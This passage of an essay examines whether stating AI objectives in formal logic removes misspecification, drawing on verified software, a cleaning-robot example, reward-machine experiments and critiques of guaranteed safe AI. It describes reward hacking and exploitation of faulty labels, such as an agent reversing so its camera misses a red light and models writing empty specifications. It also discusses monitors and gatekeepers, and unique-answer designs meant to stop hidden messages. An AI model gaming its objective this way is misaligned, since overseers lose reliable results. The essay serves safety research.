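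The same thing can happen when somebody translates a mathematics problem into a formal language. For example, the twin prime conjecture states that for every number n there is a prime p, greater than n, such that p + 2 is also prime. Suppose the person writing it in Lean leaves out "greater than n". Then p = 3 works for every n, because 3 and 5 are both prime. An AI system could prove this statement in one line, and Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would not show whether there are infinitely many such pairs.

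A slip can also make a statement false. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal statement leaves out "greater than 2", the number 2 is a counterexample, and a system could report that it had disproved the conjecture.

A system that attempts many problems will tend to pick out the faulty ones even if it isn't trying to exploit them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 formal problems are trivial because of a mistake in how they were stated, and that the system solves all 20 and 1% of the other 980. It will report about 30 solutions, and two thirds of them will be to problems nobody meant to pose. If it can solve half of the other problems, the share drops to about 4%. The rate of faulty statements is 2% in both cases, so that rate alone doesn't show how far to trust a reported solution.

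Mathematicians can often spot such a case by reading the proof. The one-line proof about twin primes never uses n, a clue like the unused precondition that Gerhart and Yelowitz noticed in the prime test. This clue is much easier to see in one line than in a proof of many thousands of lines that nobody reads.

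## Whether the evidence carries over to objectives for AI agents

The evidence so far comes mostly from compilers, kernels, libraries and servers, and applying it to AI agents with logical objectives takes an argument. One version has four premises:

1. The defects that people have found in verified software lie mostly outside what the proofs cover.
2. A logical objective is exposed in the same places: the specification, the unproved code around it, the assumptions about the environment, and the tools.
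3. These places are at least as hard to get right for an agent in an open world.
4. A system that optimises its objective exploits errors in them.

The conclusion is that writing an objective in logic moves misspecification without removing it. A few surviving errors are enough to show that logic doesn't remove it, but showing that logic moves it would require finding errors where they did not occur before.

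### The charger task, place by place

The cleaning robot's objective was ◇c ∧ □¬w, which means that it must eventually reach the charger and never enter the wet area. The places where verified software has gone wrong all have counterparts in this task.

| Verified software | Charger task | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The formula | It lets the robot touch the charger and drive off |
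| Shim layer | The labelling function | A camera misses a puddle, so w stays false |
| Environment assumptions | The simulator in which the robot learns | The simulated floor has better grip than the real one |
| Proof tools | The software that turns the formula into an automaton and a reward | The automaton lets a run leave the "failed" state |
| Verified core | The trained policy | Usually there is no proof to compare it with |

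The formula is the closest match, since it is a specification and can have wrong or missing clauses like any other.

The labelling function resembles a shim layer because it passes information about the outside world to the formal part. But it also does some of the specification's work. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), the symbols in an objective have no meaning until a labelling function ties them to states of the environment. If A is the automaton with its rewards and L the labelling function, the rewards for a run through the states s₁, s₂, … depend only on

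A(L(s₁), L(s₂), …).

Suppose an engineer redefines c from "within 0.2 metres of the charger" to "current is flowing into the battery". The formula stays the same, but the robot now has to do something different to earn the reward. A camera that misses a puddle is like a bug in a shim layer. But if the robot parks 19 centimetres short of the charger and c is still true under the first definition, the specification is wrong, even though the error is in the code that defines c and not in the formula.

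The simulator matters because the robot learns what works there. Suppose it learns to brake 10 centimetres before the wet area because the simulated robot stops within 5 centimetres. If the real floor is slippery and the real robot needs 15 centimetres to stop, it ends up 5 centimetres inside the wet area. A robot that trains on the real floor avoids this error, but it still relies on the floor staying the same.

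Errors are probably least likely in the translation of the objective into an automaton and a reward. Many projects can share the translation software, as they share proof checkers, and Jothimurugan and colleagues have proved theorems about theirs.

Researchers who study learning agents make a similar distinction. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts reward hacking, another name for specification gaming, into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the environment lets the agent bypass the task. It calls the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment together specify the task. If the robot drives through water that has spread beyond the mapped region, one can blame either the map or the assumption that the water would not spread.

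### What the location of defects shows

The premise about verified software is partly true by definition. If a proof is valid and its assumptions hold, the proved code can't violate its specification, so any remaining defect must lie elsewhere. The rest is empirical. The proofs were usually valid, with exceptions such as the unchecked module in libcrux, and there were real defects elsewhere.

One objection is that investigators found bugs outside the proofs because that is where they looked. This applies only partly to Fonseca and colleagues, who also searched the verified protocols of the three distributed systems they studied. But three systems are too few to show how much verification reduces protocol bugs. The Csmith tests of CompCert are better evidence because they mainly exercised the part of the compiler that the proof covers and found no wrong-code bugs there.

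In the comparisons with unverified compilers and distributed systems, proof seems to have removed errors from one part of the software and left the other parts roughly unchanged. The location of the bugs doesn't show that errors moved from one part to another.

The charger task allows the same comparison with a hand-written reward, which might give 10 points for reaching the charger and deduct 5 for each step in the wet area. Someone still has to write code that decides when the robot has reached the charger and when it is in the wet area, and the robot may still learn in a simulator with too much grip. The code and the simulator can both introduce errors even when no one uses logic. The formula removes the need to balance 10 against 5, but the designer has to choose between ◇c and ◇□c. A hand-written reward involves a similar choice between rewarding the robot once for arriving and rewarding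 it at every step it stays.

For this task, "moves" is therefore an overstatement. Logic removes one source of error, adds a smaller one and leaves the rest. The gain can be large, as it was for the robot with the toaster.

A specification error that has moved to another part of the system is more dangerous when having a formula makes people check that part less carefully. A designer with a machine-checked guarantee may stop testing the labelling function, much as users assumed WPA2 was secure after reading that researchers had proved it secure.

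### Open worlds and missing standards

A network can delay, lose, reorder, duplicate or corrupt a message. This list is short enough to put into a proof, and Chapar's developers could have added duplication to theirs. No such list exists for what can go wrong when a car has to recognise a red light. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, mention slush on the camera lens, glare from the sun and a truck that blocks the view, but there are others.

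Software also often has a written standard or published test vectors, and these exposed the errors in libcrux and FrodoKEM. Nobody publishes test vectors for "too wet to drive on", let alone for "harm", and two people who disagree about whether a remark harmed someone can't settle it by consulting a document.

People usually start from a description in ordinary language, and translating it into logic is unreliable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of agents built on language models, found that automatic translations tend to be well-formed but often have the wrong meaning. It warns that verification based on them can give false assurance. In *RM-VLM* (2026), a language model writes both the propositions and the automaton from a description of the task, and a model that interprets images decides when each proposition is true. Its developers treat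 these labels as unreliable. Errors can therefore come from either model, whereas the charger task used a short formula and a few lines of code in their place.

But many useful agents don't work in an open world. A charger can report whether current is flowing, which makes it almost certain whether c is true, and a warehouse can keep water away from the robots. Formulas like the robot's are also short, whereas seL4's abstract specification has 4,900 lines. The pattern "reach this, avoid that" suits thousands of tasks, which means many people can review it and a single correction can serve everyone who uses it.

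A short formula can look simpler than it is, though. If h means "a person is harmed", the formula □¬h is even shorter than the charger formula, but nearly all the difficulty is in the code that decides when h is true. Brevity also helps readers notice wrong clauses more than missing ones, such as the guarantee missing from IronFleet's 85 lines.

The premise therefore holds for objectives about harm or about whatever an agent might meet on a public road. It is doubtful for narrow tasks in controlled environments, where a logical objective may be easier to get right than an operating system's specification.

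### Agents with faulty labels

An optimiser doesn't exploit every error. Suppose each step of delay multiplies the cleaning robot's reward by 0.99, and a route through unmapped water is ten steps shorter than the dry route. The wet route then earns about 11% more, so training pushes the robot towards it. The parking error creates no such incentive. The robot earns its reward once it is within 20 centimetres of the charger, and driving further doesn't change that reward, so training never teaches it to make contact. If the water spreads only after training, the robot may drive through it or miss it by chance.

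Direct evidence from agents with logical objectives is limited, partly because most of this research assumes perfect labels. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave simulated agents imperfect labels. A mining robot had to dig up and deliver gold, but could not tell it from a worthless mineral. If a cell had a 30% chance of containing gold, one method raised its estimate of having found some to 51% (1 − 0.7²) after a second dig, although digging the same cell again cannot help. Robots using this method kept digging in one place. With another method, a driving agent often ran a red light by reversing through the junction, so its forward-facing camera could not see the light. A cleaning robot often stayed in the foyer while its estimate that the kitchen was clean kept rising. Agents whose method estimated their progress from their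 whole history did nearly as well as agents with perfect labels. *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a simpler test that added errors to the labels only after training. According to Li, Chen and colleagues, the agents coped badly. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) had agents learn the automaton itself from unreliable labels. These agents did about as well as agents given a correct automaton written by hand.

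These experiments support the premise about exploitation less than they seem to. In the 2024 study, the rewards during training came from the correct labels, and only the agent's own estimate of its progress was wrong, so the agent never earned an undeserved reward for running the red light. The charger task is more vulnerable to exploitation because the same faulty labels would also determine the reward. The evidence that training leads models to exploit errors in a specification comes mainly from the models that learned to write empty specifications.

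The experiments show that an agent given a correct formula can still fail if the labels are wrong. They also show that better estimation can correct much of the problem, at least in small simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answer and can train on it.

### Policies that nobody has proved correct

In one respect, the comparison with verified software makes logical objectives look more reliable than they are. CompCert and seL4 have a proof that the program meets its specification. A trained policy usually has no such proof, since training only makes it more likely to satisfy the formula. SPECTRL reached success rates of at least 97%, so up to 3 runs in 100 could still violate the formula, and the formula itself may be wrong.

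In the notation of the sorting example, both C ⊆ S and S ⊆ I are in doubt. A logical objective can therefore go wrong in the same places as verified software, but without the assurance that the system meets its specification. It does give testers a definite criterion for counting failures.

Proving the policy correct would close this gap, but the policies that matter most are too large to verify. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used testing library, said that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. He added that a common simplification, treating the model's rounded numbers as exact, makes the conclusions irrelevant.

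Developers can instead check an agent's actions as it takes them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey, calls this the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production, but says it guarantees safety only for the next step or the next few. The survey also cites a study in which blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead agents to complete their tasks safely. In the charger task, a monitor could stop the robot at the edge of the wet area every time, and the robot might then sit there until its battery ran out.

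Another option is to prove things about an AI system's outputs rather than about the system itself. David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes this plan in *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution. He compares an unsafe AI system to uranium, which people can use inside a containment vessel. The system would work in isolation and deliver only software or small neural networks, each with a proof that it meets a specification. The evidence from verified software applies much more directly to this plan, because most of what the system delivers would be verified software.

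### Critics of guaranteed safe AI

Hatfield-Dodds also argued that guaranteed safe AI, the proposal to prove an AI system safe relative to a world model and a safety specification, doesn't solve the problem. He told its supporters "you've just moved it around a bit", because they would now have to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time listing what could go wrong and asking whether it would. He still called verification an important part of a portfolio of approaches.

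In a longer critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) points to the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to check it for internal bugs, but nobody proved that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

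The proposals attempt much more than the rover's engineers did. One calls for a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes. Simulating a human body would also need data on the body's starting state. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data.

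He also raises a problem unrelated to computing power. Even if the proof about the DNA machine is correct, the machine's buyer can't easily tell whether the physical machine matches the proof or has a faulty part or hidden change. Verified software had a mild version of this problem when a status page listed the unchecked libcrux module as verified.

A commenter on Dickson's post objects that Dickson addresses a harder task than the one proposed. A machine that provably can't make certain listed pathogens doesn't need a model of the human body, because it only has to compare sequences with a list. This is a fair correction. The specification is manageable because a program can check whether a sequence is on a list, even though it can't check whether the sequence is harmless. But the specification would miss any dangerous sequence that nobody has listed.

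Dalrymple and colleagues had answered several of these points in advance. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. It can also specify what people might do instead of predicting what they will do. For example, the model might let a pedestrian step in any direction at up to two metres a second, and the proof would have to hold for every possible step. The developers of CompCert-KVX used the same remedy when they replaced a definite result in their processor model with "undefined". Allowing more possibilities makes a model harder to falsify, but a robot that has to allow for every possible step may hardly move.

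They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then world models accurate enough for safety proofs must be possible. This doesn't follow, because a dangerous plan only needs a model that is accurate along one route, while a safety proof needs one that is accurate along every route the system could take.

The most persuasive reply from advocates of world models is that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The seL4 case only partly supports this, since its published list of assumptions helped auditors but did not by itself reveal the crash in cache handling.

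Some of Dickson's objections have held up better than others. He expected AI to help with proofs but saw little sign that it would help with models and specifications. AI agents now write tens of thousands of lines of verified code, and they write correct specifications for most programming contest problems. But these tasks have clear right answers, and AI has made no comparable progress on specifications of harm.

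### A narrower programme since 2025

The British research agency ARIA has funded the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Its original aims included building a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs against a specification. In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it would no longer fund specialised AI systems for the programme, because general models had improved faster than expected. It redirected the money to tools for modelling and proof.

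Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, gave another reason to like such tools. He said a proof checker's feedback is much harder for an AI system to game than test results, because a proof has to cover all cases. That is true if someone other than the AI system has set the specification, which was not the case for the models that Yan and colleagues trained.

Dalrymple's successor, Ammann, restated the programme's aims in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will start with cybersecurity. She also writes that as proof scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Hatfield-Dodds made a similar point, but Ammann treats it as a reason to build better tools for people who write and check specifications. These tools would bring up edge cases, counterexamples and hidden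 assumptions, and monitors would compare the model with what happens in practice. She also raises the problem of whose preferences a specification should reflect when the people it affects accept different risks, which software projects seldom face.

Ammann cites an American military research programme in which seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew. This is good evidence for verified infrastructure but little evidence about logical objectives, because the testers were trying to break into the software, not checking whether an agent had been given the right goal.

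*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, makes a similarly modest case for verification. It states that verification "cannot eliminate all risks" but can secure a substantial share of vulnerable components, and that AI coding agents could make it affordable.

In the interview, given after he had left the post, Dalrymple limits the approach to uses where people can reliably audit the specification of what counts as a hazard. This amounts to accepting that open-ended objectives are harder to get right. When The Cognitive Revolution's host worries that a world model only passes his uncertainty "from one place to another", Dalrymple replies that good scientific theories are short, so experts can check them even if the proofs built on them are too long for anyone to read. He adds that the model doesn't have to predict events, only to support statements such as that the probability of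 three simultaneous hurricanes is below 1%. This answer is reasonable for power grids and supply chains, but it doesn't help with concepts that no scientific theory defines. His 2024 paper notes that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic to people without data about their cells.

For AI systems that nobody trusts, Dalrymple proposes an even stricter condition, that each problem should have exactly one correct answer. A system asked to design a mask would have to meet limits on cost, weight and efficiency, and then perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as having the smoothest possible shape, until only one design was left. It would also have to prove that no other design qualifies. The repaired sorting specification already meets this condition for lists of numbers, since each input has only one acceptable result. Because the system has no choice of answer, it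 can't hide a message in the design or pick an answer that serves some other purpose. Dalrymple guesses that such problems account for 5 to 12% of economic output.

A specification that allows only one answer can still select the wrong one. If nobody lists comfort among the criteria for a mask, the top-ranked design may be one that people take off after ten minutes. The ranking could even make this more likely. Dalrymple and colleagues argued that a safety specification reduces the pressure to keep optimising if a system can fully satisfy it. A rule that accepts only the top-ranked design brings that pressure back, and that design will tend to sacrifice whatever the criteria leave out.
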